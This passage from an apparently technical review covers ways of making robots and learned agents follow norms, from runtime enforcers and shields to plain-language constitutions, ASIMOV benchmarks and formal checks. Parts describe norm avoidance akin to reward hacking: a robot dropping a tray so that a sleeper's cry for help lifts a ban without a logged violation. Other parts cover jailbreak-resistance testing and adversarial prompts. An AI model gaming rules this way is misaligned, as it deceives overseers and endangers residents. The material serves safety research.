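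| Option | People go to | Services come from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use a nearby area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 3 | Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 4 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 5 | Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 6 | Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

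The agent chooses option 4. Without it, options 1 and 5 would tie, although option 1 sends people into danger and option 5 only brings help from too far away. Ranking the norms would distinguish these violations, which the formula treats alike because it uses the same penalty for every norm.

The agent can also violate a norm knowingly. Meneguzzi and colleagues allow this because a violation is sometimes the only way to reach a goal. In the bedroom example, the agent would take the hall if the penalty were large enough. But like the planner, it would still go through the bedroom if the hall were blocked. Designers can prevent this by setting a maximum number of violations. If the agent enters the bedroom, it stores the belief `violated(b1)`. This could trigger a plan for the agent to announce itself, but Meneguzzi and colleagues leave such repairs to future work.

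Norms can also filter plans without scoring them. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that runs a plan only if the person concerned would permit it. Suppose Karli tells the agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, and later tells it not to share her medical records. The later, broader ban overrides the first instruction, so the agent stops sharing. If she gives the instructions in the opposite order, her children become an exception to the ban.

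In this system, "must" only makes an action permissible and doesn't give the agent any intention to do it. That may be enough to protect medical records. But if ALMI's rule about falls worked this way, the robot would be allowed to call an ambulance and might never do so.

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a layer on top of an agent's decisions that can block actions or add them. In the paper's example, a search robot must tell the other searchers that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another. Once the robot has surveyed the room, the layer sets a "waiting" flag and blocks any move to another room until the robot has sent the message. If the robot's own program offers only the blocked move, the layer can insert the message. Giving the robot a goal of sending the message wouldn't guarantee that it went out in time. The norm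 is kept separate from the program because the robot may work under different rules at the next emergency.

### Ethical governors

An ethical governor assesses a robot's options and removes the unacceptable ones. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan described an early example in 2009, designed to constrain lethal action by an autonomous system. Waldner and colleagues trace their own work back to it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) cites a later governor for a robot that mediates between patients and their caregivers.

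Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on a governor with a "consequence engine", which predicts the likely outcome of each option before a set of safety and ethical rules selects one. They treated the governor's decisions as an agent program to verify them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) lists agent-based examples for a smart home, an unmanned aircraft and a person approaching a hazard.

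A governor of this kind depends on the options it receives. If the household robot's controller proposes both routes to the study, the governor can reject the one through the bedroom. If the controller proposes only the bedroom route, the governor can stop the robot but can't propose the hall route instead.

### SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues put the rules in a separate system, SLEEC@run.time, which can also order the robot to do something new. It runs in a loop with four stages:

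1. Monitor: software turns the robot's sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. Analyse: the enforcer checks which rules apply.
3. Plan: it works out what those rules oblige the robot to do.
4. Execute: another component turns each obligation into tasks, and the robot's own task manager runs them in place of the tasks it had planned.

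In their notation, the bedroom rule could be:

```
SCOPE Night
RULE B1
IF the robot is at the bedroom door THEN wait outside
UNLESS someone inside calls for help
IN WHICH CASE enter AND announce
```

The robot's planner doesn't include this rule, so it sends the robot by the short route to the bedroom door, where the enforcer makes it wait. The planner may keep choosing that route unless someone also marks the door as off limits in the planner. A call for help sends the robot in only if it is already at the door. Bringing it from the kitchen would take another rule, and making it announce itself after a wrongful entry would take one more.

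De Sanctis and colleagues divide the situations a robot can be in into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered.
- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule is triggered, and the robot can return to the respectful region by fulfilling its obligations.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because the rules miss something important, or because it fails to fulfil an obligation.

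The names of these regions can mislead. The robot enters the critical region when a patient is ready for lunch, because a rule then requires it to deliver the meal. The enforcer also classifies a situation that the rules fail to cover as respectful, because no rule is triggered. The definition of the respectful region assumes that the rules are complete, which nobody can guarantee.

The rules run as an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can execute step by step. At each step, the machine clears the old obligations, evaluates all the rules in parallel and outputs the new obligations. For example, if a patient has stopped exercising after too few repetitions and the robot has already encouraged them, the exercise rule obliges the robot to ask them on its screen how they want to proceed. Before deployment, engineers can run the same model on random inputs to check, for instance,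 that it never requires the robot to open and close a door at the same time.

The model runs on its own server, so engineers can replace the rules while the robot is working, without changing its controller. This makes it easier to adapt the robot to a new patient or building. But a robot that was following the old rules can be in violation as soon as a new one takes effect. Waldner and colleagues tested such a change with their robot arm. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when a new rule took effect, and in 112 of those the change withdrew the permission that had allowed it to be there. Under the repair duty, the arm moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Engineers who update a household robot's rules at night would need a similar repair duty in case the robot is already in the bedroom.

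### What the tests of SLEEC@run.time measured

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions from their rehabilitation scenario, and its output was as expected in every case. The obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change in conditions, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and most of the delay came from the rest of the enforcer and from communication between the components.

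The robot was a small wheeled TurtleBot 4, and the enforcer ran on a workstation connected to it by Wi-Fi. The test software supplied the conditions in place of the robot's perception and recorded the resulting tasks in place of its actuators, so the robot didn't have to recognise a tired patient or deliver a meal. The expected answers came from the formal meaning of the rules, so the 750 successes show that the software applies the rules as written, not that the rules are good. For example, the test would count the result as correct when the mealtime rule fails to alert a nurse about an awake patient at risk of low blood sugar.

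A delay of 76 milliseconds hardly matters for meals and exercises, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 7.6 centimetres in that time, which could matter near a person's foot.

To test how the system handles more rules, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Evaluation time grew almost with the square of the total number of clauses. About half of the rule sets took less than 300 milliseconds to evaluate. A set about the size of the largest realistic one they considered, with 39 rules for a car, took about 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for rule sets that people write by hand.

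They also installed the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, and demonstrated the exercise rule. ARI showed the next exercise or asked for the patient's input, depending on the rule's conditions. This version didn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't enforce the rule's one-minute rest.

### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a much simpler enforcer for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Its one rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A BDI agent with a single plan applies the rule. An interceptor program between the navigation software and the wheels passes on speed commands unchanged until the agent orders a stop, then replaces each command with zero.

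In simulation, the robot had to visit three inspection points in a nuclear store and return. It came too close to obstacles so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep it from planning paths through unsafe areas. The agent still had to stop the robot several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

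These tests support using a backup, because the navigation software alone would have let the robot get too close. They also show the drawback of keeping a rule out of the planner. The robot kept driving into situations where the enforcer had to stop it, and the researchers had to change the navigation software anyway.

Stopping may not be enough either. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, so something else has to limit its speed near obstacles. Because the interceptor replaces every command, including one to reverse, a robot that has stopped beside a wall may be unable to back away. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a stopped robot isn't necessarily safe, for example near a hazard, and that a full safety case would need recovery procedures.

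### The case for and against outside enforcement

The main advantage of an outside enforcer is that it can be small enough to check. Safe-ROS's interceptor has only two possible responses to each command, so engineers can examine both. They can't examine every possible response of navigation software that estimates the robot's position and plans paths from noisy laser scans. An outside enforcer is also easy to replace, and it can supervise many kinds of controller, including learned ones.

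Some runtime enforcers still depend on other parts of the robot's system. Every command passes through Safe-ROS's interceptor, so the interceptor can block a faulty navigation program. But Safe-ROS shares its computer and laser scanner with the navigation software, although Benjumea and colleagues want to separate them eventually. SLEEC@run.time passes its obligations to the robot's own task manager, so if that software fails, the robot may not do what the rules require.

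Sharing sensors with the navigation software is a serious weakness because the enforcer has no other source of information. If the scanner misses a glass door, neither the navigation software nor the safety agent will stop the robot. A second sensor of a different type would help more than better rule software. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) considers a related problem, in which robots are forbidden to enter an office occupied by another robot but the monitor doesn't observe every action.

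An enforcer may also interrupt the robot at a dangerous moment. If a rule requires ALMI to do something else while it is carrying boiling pasta, switching tasks immediately could scald the user. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to reach a stable state before it changes tasks. This makes the takeover safer but slower, and the 76 milliseconds don't include the wait. In an emergency, the robot could call for help while putting down the pot, but only if its software can do both at once.

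Doing nothing can also break a rule. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a care robot that must leave the room as soon as the family arrives and must hold a device as soon as the doctor asks. If both happen at once and the robot stops, it breaks both rules. The paper also proves that an agent can always obey a set of rules that only forbid actions at the next step. But the proof relies on a "wait" action that changes nothing and that no rule can forbid, and a drone with an almost empty battery has no such action.

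An enforcer that checks only the current step also can't steer the robot away from a conflict several steps ahead. A planner sometimes can, as in the flood example, where simulating the whole plan showed that area 2 would become unsafe. It therefore makes sense to give the planner the rules that affect routes and schedules, and to use an outside enforcer as a backup for rules where a single violation could be serious.

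An enforcer cannot give the robot an ability it lacks. SLEEC@run.time can order the rehabilitation robot to alert a nurse, but the robot cannot carry out the order if it has lost its network connection. De Sanctis and colleagues count a robot as enforceable only if it can fulfil its obligations, so engineers have to check this before installing the rules. They also need a fallback for when a capability fails, such as a loud alarm that works without a network.

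## Norms for robots run by learned models

The enforcers described so far mostly supervise handwritten software, but many robots now get their behaviour from training. Some learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, and others take directions from a large model trained on text, images and video. Neither kind has a line of code where an engineer could insert the bedroom rule. Developers can instead build a norm into the training, write it in plain language in the model's prompt, or have a separate program check each decision before the robot carries it out.

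### Shields

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which assigns an action to every state. To do this, it estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can from then on. It then picks the action with the highest estimate.

A shield blocks actions that would lead to a forbidden state. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes shields that engineers derive from temporal-logic formulas and a simplified model of the environment. The aircraft shield that Scarbro and colleagues adapted for unreliable cameras is of the same type.

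The model of the environment lets a shield act early. If a household robot needs 40 centimetres to stop from full speed, blocking only its last move across the bedroom threshold would be too late to keep it out. The shield therefore also forbids the robot from being at full speed less than 40 centimetres from the door, and blocks acceleration that would lead to that state.

Neufeld thinks temporal logic suits simple safety limits better than legal or ethical norms. For example, a car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. To apply this norm, the software must encode that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as safe. An engineer can translate this into temporal logic by hand, but may well make a mistake.

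### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues introduced a normative supervisor, which reasons with the norms directly. Take a car at a red light with a cyclist 80 centimetres from its right side. The supervisor works in five steps:

1. A labelling function turns the state into facts: the light is red, and there is an object within a metre on the right.
2. A translator adds the norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic, where one rule can defeat another. They include the ban, the permission, and two "counts as" rules. One states that turning right counts as proceeding, and the other that moving within a metre of an object counts as unsafe.
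3. The translator adds that the car can do only one thing at a time, so a duty to do one action forbids all the others.
4. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. Turning right would be unsafe here, so the permission does not apply and the turn is forbidden. With no cyclist, the permission would defeat the ban.
5. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the car takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores them by how much of the normative system they violate and offers the least bad.

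The supervisor needs no model of the environment, only the labels for the current state, but it can't foresee violations. Neufeld gives the example of a car on a road that runs into private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, and the car has to turn back and look for another route, when it could have taken a legal one from the start.

### Why a single penalty fails

An agent can learn to plan around such places if violations cost it something during training. The normative supervisor can provide the signal, because the prover already determines whether an action is forbidden. Neufeld defines a second reward function:

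R<sub>norm</sub>(*s*, *a*) = −1 if the prover can show that *a* is forbidden in state *s*, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying this by the size of a penalty and adding the result to the reward for the task lets a valuable enough task outweigh the penalty, as with the robot that walks in on the user in the bathroom to serve a meal. Suppose that robot can walk in, knock and wait, or give up.

| Action | Task value | Violations | Total with a penalty of 3 | Total with a penalty of 5 |
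|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in now | 10 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Knock and wait | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Go back to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot walks in if the penalty is 3 and knocks if it is 5. But if a prompt meal were worth 12 points, the robot would walk in even with a penalty of 5.

Multi-objective training keeps separate estimates for the task and the norms, Q<sub>task</sub> and Q<sub>norm</sub>, and brings them together only when the agent chooses an action. Neufeld tests two ways of choosing:

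- Weighted: take the action with the highest Q<sub>task</sub> + *w* × Q<sub>norm</sub>, where *w* is a positive weight.
- Ranked: keep only the actions with the highest Q<sub>norm</sub>, then take the one with the highest Q<sub>task</sub> among them.

Under the ranked method, the robot knocks no matter how valuable a prompt meal is. The size of the penalty no longer matters either, because doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every policy and the same policy still has the lowest.

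The weighted method gains less from this. A weight of 5 on the norm estimate favours the same behaviour as a penalty of 5 in a single reward, whereas the ranking changes the robot's priorities. Neufeld cites a proof that a large enough *w* exists whenever a compliant policy does, but somebody still has to find it.

### What happened in Pac-Man

Neufeld tried both methods in a small version of the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the norm forbids eating blue ghosts. Obeying it means giving up the 200 points a ghost is worth. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor blocking forbidden moves.

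| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task and norms | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Task and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted and ranked methods produced identical results, so they share a row. With training alone, Pac-Man still ate a ghost about once every seven games. The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made the agent play badly, probably because its strategy still relied on eating the ghost. With both combined, the agent won the most games, scored highest, and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. That was an accident, in which Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he swallowed the pellet that turns ghosts blue.

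More problems appeared in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent had to estimate Q-values from a few features of the scene instead of storing one for every state. Under the ranked method, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he couldn't violate any norms. A household robot trained the same way might also avoid violations by never leaving its charger.

Another failure came from the agent's features. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The trained agent kept avoiding both because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. Once each colour had its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The norms and the prover were correct throughout. The grounding problem also applies to learned policies, which cannot follow a norm that depends on a distinction missing from their inputs.

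The training signal also handles repair duties badly. These are duties that apply once another duty has been broken. Suppose the robot must stay out of the bedroom and, if it enters, must announce itself. Because the robot must stay out and can do only one thing at a time, entering is forbidden with or without an announcement. Both ways of entering receive the same penalty, so the training gives the robot no incentive to announce itself. Neufeld suggests graded penalties but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them.

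### Agents that create their own exceptions

If one norm overrides another, the agent is not penalized for breaking the weaker one. This is right in Neufeld's example of a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. But an agent that itself caused the emergency also avoids the penalty.

Alcaraz calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The bedroom rule can be avoided like this because the ban on entering lapses when someone inside calls for help. A robot that gains from the shortcut could learn that dropping a tray outside the door startles the sleeper into shouting for help. It could then go through without a violation appearing in its log.

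The problem arose while Alcaraz was building a training pipeline named π-NoCCHIO. The learning agent plays Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a group of advisers plays Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. They give reasons why a norm does or doesn't apply in a given situation, and one reason can defeat another. For example, a ban on speeding might not apply when a passenger is injured, but might apply again if the street is crowded. A symbolic reasoning program uses these arguments to determine whether the norm holds, so people can inspect the grounds for each decision even though the agent's policy remains opaque.

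Alcaraz trained agents in several versions of a simulated taxi task and tracked their rewards and violations during training. One group used strict ranking, and another used a modified form called δ-lexicographic selection. Since writing out every reason by hand would take too long for a real robot, he also developed an algorithm that extracts the reasons from data, and compared its accuracy with that of a standard classifier.

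His tests of norm avoidance vary three conditions: whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether the agent could have reached its goal without defeating it, and whether a second goal forces the agent to defeat it anyway. These conditions help distinguish the cases with the tray. If a nightmare made the resident call out, the robot did nothing wrong. If the hall was free and the robot dropped the tray, its behaviour is suspicious. If its orders included waking the resident for medicine and the resident then asked for help, the exception arose from legitimate work.

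Cancelling every exception that the robot itself brought about would go too far, because a robot that accidentally dropped a tray could not then help someone who tripped over it. Telling an accident from a deliberate act requires some account of why the robot acted, and a policy made of numbers doesn't supply one. Alcaraz proposes a mitigation strategy for reinforcement learning but leaves formal guarantees and more complex environments to future work.

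### How a robot checks a plain-language constitution

All these methods need somebody to define the facts that the norms mention. A plain-language constitution avoids this, because a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can apply the rules as they are written. The check is simple:

1. The model receives a camera image, the user's instruction or a proposed action, and the constitution.
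2. The prompt asks whether the action would violate the constitution.
3. If the answer is yes, the robot refuses or looks for another action. If it is no, the model passes the action to the software that controls the robot's movements.

Suppose the constitution contains the rule "Do not put anything flammable on a hot surface" and a child asks the robot to put a teddy bear on the stove. The rule doesn't mention bears or stoves, but the model has learned from its training data that plush burns and that a glowing stove ring is hot, so nobody has to define a measure for either. In the York language, the same rule would need the measures `itemFlammable` and `surfaceHot`, and software to determine their values.

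People wrote the first robot constitutions by hand, so the rules covered only hazards they could think of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2025, introduced a way to automate the process. A model takes a photograph of a real scene or a hospital's injury report, generates an undesirable situation from it, and writes rules that would prevent that situation. Another step, automatic amendment, searches for situations in which a rule would give the wrong answer and rewrites the rule to allow for them. For example, a ban on handing people knives would stop a robot from giving one to a cook who asks for it, so an amendment might limit the ban to children and people who seem distressed.

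The paper also introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's verdicts with those of people. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, and in one comparison, amending a constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores are based on few human labels and on models now several generations old, so they are best read as an early sign that written rules could change a model's verdicts.

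### Lessons from science fiction

Three of the same researchers, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, looked for harder dilemmas in fiction for *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025). They had a language model recall the moments in 824 films, novels, series and scientific books when a robot or an AI made an important decision. The model described each situation in general terms and added good and bad alternatives to the machine's choice. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. One question is what a spacecraft's computer should do when a crew member it has locked out asks to come back in.

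Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The machines in the stories made the choice that people wanted in only 21.2% of cases. Answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, matched people's choices far more often. The researchers also tested the model with an adversarial prompt meant to reverse its sense of good and bad.

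| Rules in the prompt | Agreement, normal setting | Agreement, adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

An amended version of Asimov's laws scored highest in the normal setting, at 95.8%, ahead of the rules generated from the stories. On 189 answers, the gap between 95.8% and 91.0% is only nine answers, so the wording of a constitution made little difference in this setting. The gap between having a constitution and having none is also hard to interpret, because the two conditions used different questions. The model had to say whether an answer violated the rules when it was given them, and whether the answer was desirable when it wasn't, which Sermanet and colleagues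 acknowledge is a vaguer and harder question.

The wording matters much more when someone is trying to mislead the model. "Do what is best for humanity" relies entirely on the model's idea of what is best, so it fails when that idea is reversed. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on that idea and should hold up better. However, specific rules make a constitution longer. The one that scored 92.3% in the adversarial setting has more than 309,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. Few users or regulators would read a constitution that long, which weakens one advantage of having written rules.

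Amending Asimov's laws improved them in the normal setting but made them much worse in the adversarial one. Across many constitutions, the average gain peaked at 3.7 percentage points after two rounds of amendment, but some constitutions got worse. Amendment improved a rule from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* that let a robot use violence in self-defence. The model identified this as a loophole and ruled out self-defence that could hurt a person.

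A model assembles longer constitutions by comparing each new rule with those already on the list and rejecting the new rule if it overlaps with a more important one or raises ethical problems. While building one list of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 for overlap and 579 for ethical problems. Like the York tool that checks rules in pairs, this method compares only two rules at a time, so it can miss conflicts among three. Sermanet and colleagues do not intend these constitutions for robots that need safety guarantees, and they want people to review any constitution before a robot uses it.

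### The successors of ASIMOV

Asking a model to judge an answer written in words says little about whether it would notice the danger through a camera. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced in September 2025, tests this directly. It has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge how serious it is, and predict whether an action, such as alerting the grandmother, would help.
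- 287 generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous. The model has to find the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.
- 164 images with rules about a particular robot's body. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and must use both for anything between 10 and 20. The user asks the model to point to objects it can safely handle, and pointing at an unsuitable one counts as a violation.

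GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury in the written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%. The top models scored only 74% at predicting the effect of an action. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising danger in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and placed the last chance to intervene within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average.

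The third part, the closest to a written directive, produced the worst results. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across all the models. Among the best models, mistakes were most common with rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. These models had learned a great deal about what hurts people but much less about what a given robot could do. Jindal and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason reduced the problem. The models they trained to reason explicitly about such rules outperformed all the others.

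In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that the model was much better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Gemini Robotics ER 2 acts as a robot's high-level planner and calls other software to move the body. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and restarted it once the area was clear. Hansen and Xu also announced a benchmark for models in this role, which tests whether they enforce safety rules, watch their surroundings, recognise tasks the robot can't do, and ask a person when something is unclear.

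*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews ASIMOV-Agentic, another test from the Gemini Robotics team. The test covers decisions to stop or continue and decisions to carry out, check or refuse a task, including tasks that would exceed the robot's reach or payload. It doesn't include faults that occur at a set moment or disturbances while the robot is working. The review also finds that no benchmark of timely safety responses measures the whole delay on a physical robot, from the first sign of danger to the end of the movement.

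ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the newest ASIMOV benchmark, tests whether people can talk a robot's model into ignoring its rules. Google DeepMind released it on 10 November 2026, the same day that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the company's most capable model for controlling robots. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the time. That is much higher than the 23.3% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored without rules in the science-fiction test, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. A patient attacker may still get through. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and attempts are independent, somebody who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

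### A model proposes and a formal check decides

A constitution asks the model to police itself, or asks another model to do so. The alternative is to let the model suggest actions and have a formal method decide which of them the robot may carry out. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, apply this to driving:

1. Software describes the road, the car and the surrounding traffic in words.
2. A language model ranks a few pairs of actions from best to worst. Each pair combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane".
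3. A translator turns each pair into temporal logic. "Stop", for example, becomes F G(standing still), meaning that at some point the car comes to rest and stays at rest.
4. It adds formal traffic rules, including the safe-distance rule from German law.
5. Software computes the reachable set for each moment. This is the set of positions and speeds the car could reach while it satisfies the formulas and avoids every place where another road user is predicted to be.
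6. If the set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the software rejects the pair and tries the next one. If no pair passes, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that it has already computed.

In one test, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and its user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This plan failed because the vehicle in front would occupy all the remaining space, leaving the reachable set empty 2.4 seconds ahead. Keeping the same speed in that lane also failed. The third choice, slowing down in the current lane, avoided a collision.

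It still failed when the software added the traffic rules. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without a reason. So the car used its fail-safe manoeuvre and stopped. Lin and colleagues define a fail-safe manoeuvre as a sufficient reason to brake abruptly, so this exception always holds when the car needs it.

The software slightly overestimates the reachable set, so an empty set proves that the action can't work. A non-empty set doesn't quite prove that the car can carry out the action, so a planner still has to find a path inside the set. If the planner can't find one, the car uses the fail-safe manoeuvre. The guarantee also assumes that other road users stay within the limits the software predicts.

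Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's top three suggestions passed the formal check for collisions in 99.8% of cases on average. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of that experiment because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them. The model's first suggestion passed in only 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of action, which is why the check matters. Putting the traffic rules into the prompt as plain text made safe suggestions only slightly more common, so Lin and colleagues enforce the rules in the formal check instead.

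SANDRA relies on traffic rules that experts had already formalised, but nobody has formalised the rules for most buildings. RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots that take their plans from a language model, uses a second language model, kept separate from the user's instructions, to turn general safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings into temporal-logic constraints for that place. For example, "Do not block emergency exits" might become G ¬(parked at door 3). A formal method then compares the robot's plan with the constraints and changes the plan if they conflict. But if the second model omits door 4, the formal method will approve a plan that blocks it, because it checks the plan only against the constraints that the model wrote.

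*LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer that developers can add to almost any robot that a large model controls. The layer has three gates, which use the same safety policy as the planner. Sharing a policy keeps the gates and the planner from following different rules, but a hazard left out of the policy is missing from the planner and all three gates. The gates therefore protect better against a planner that disobeys the policy than against a gap in the policy.

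### Broad coverage or guarantees

Supporters of plain-language rules can cite the teddy bear example, since no engineer would list every flammable object, and the example of the plumber under the sink, which shows how soon a formal rule meets a case it doesn't cover. Supporters of formal rules can reply that a model that answers correctly 19 times out of 20 gives no assurance about the next instruction, and that someone may be trying to mislead it. Both criticisms are right, but the first is about how many situations formal rules cover, while the second is about how reliably a model answers.

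The constitution tests measure agreement with people about scenes that somebody has already selected and described. The description itself can help a model comply. In *NormAct*, Gemini 3 Pro complied far more often once it had a written account of the scene, which a robot in a kitchen would not get. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, notes that tests with fixed questions miss how a robot's own actions change the danger it has to judge. A model may correctly answer that a pan of hot oil should stay away from a child while the robot it controls is already swinging the pan towards one.

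Delays and timing errors make it harder for robots run by learned models to follow rules. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which leading coding models, controlling a real robot arm, took about 30 minutes over tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds. Models built for robots are much faster, but Gemini Robotics ER 2 is still off by 0.96 seconds on average when identifying the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 48 centimetres in that time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop when people come near as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A conventional sensor that cuts the power is still the better choice for stopping a robot near people.

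The formal results are narrower but firmer. They show whether an action stays within the stated rules if the software's picture of the world is correct, but not whether the rules cover what matters. If a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, a human driver slows down because a child may follow. SANDRA's check would accept both slowing down and driving on unless its predictions included the child. The language model's ranking is useful here because it can put "decelerate" first for a reason that isn't in any of the formulas.

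The check can also block a good suggestion. A model might propose crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through, and a check that includes the rule against crossing but not the exception for ambulances would reject it. This mistake is usually less serious than a collision, and engineers can find it in the log and add the exception.

This suggests putting rules with measurable conditions and serious consequences if broken, such as safe distances and limits on where a robot may go, in a formal check that the model can't overrule, and using a constitution to cover hazards that nobody has listed. The cases in which the constitution makes the robot refuse are also worth collecting. If the robot keeps declining to put things on the stove, engineers can fit a temperature sensor and write a formal rule, so that avoiding the hazard no longer depends on the model's judgement.

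## Checking that a robot complies

A household that takes in a care robot, or a regulator that lets a driverless car onto the road, needs a reason to believe that the machine will follow its rules. Engineers can set out that reason as an argument with six premises:

- The written rules express the norm.
- Every behaviour of a model of the robot obeys the rules.
- The model matches the robot's software.
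- The robot's measures report the world correctly.
- Its actions finish in the time that the model allows.
- Its surroundings stay within the model's assumptions.

The robot complies with the norm if all six are true, but it may not if even one is false, however strong the evidence for the others. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, an assurance case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) combines formal verification with an assurance case for a robot that inspects nuclear sites.

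| Premise | Main evidence | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules express the norm | Review by the people concerned, worked examples | No |
| The model obeys the rules | Model checking | Yes |
| The model matches the software | Code generated from the model, checks on the program itself, monitoring | Partly |
| The measures are correct | Tests of sensors and perception software | No |
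| The actions finish in time | Timing tests on the robot | Partly, for software but not for motors or phone networks |
| The surroundings stay within the assumptions | Simulation, trials, monitoring | No |

### Rules and designs as timed processes

The York group uses model checking to establish that a model obeys the rules. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. If it finds a way for the model to break a rule, it prints the sequence of events that leads to the violation, called a counterexample.

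The York tools describe both the rules and the robot in tock-CSP, where each *tock* is a unit of time. Engineers draw the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language with boxes for states, arrows for the moves between them and notes for time limits, and a tool translates the drawing into tock-CSP. In the firefighting drone's diagram, for example, the drone moves from the starting state to a recording state if the wind isn't strong and the temperature is above 35°C. While it records, the drone checks for people and reads its battery level once per time unit.

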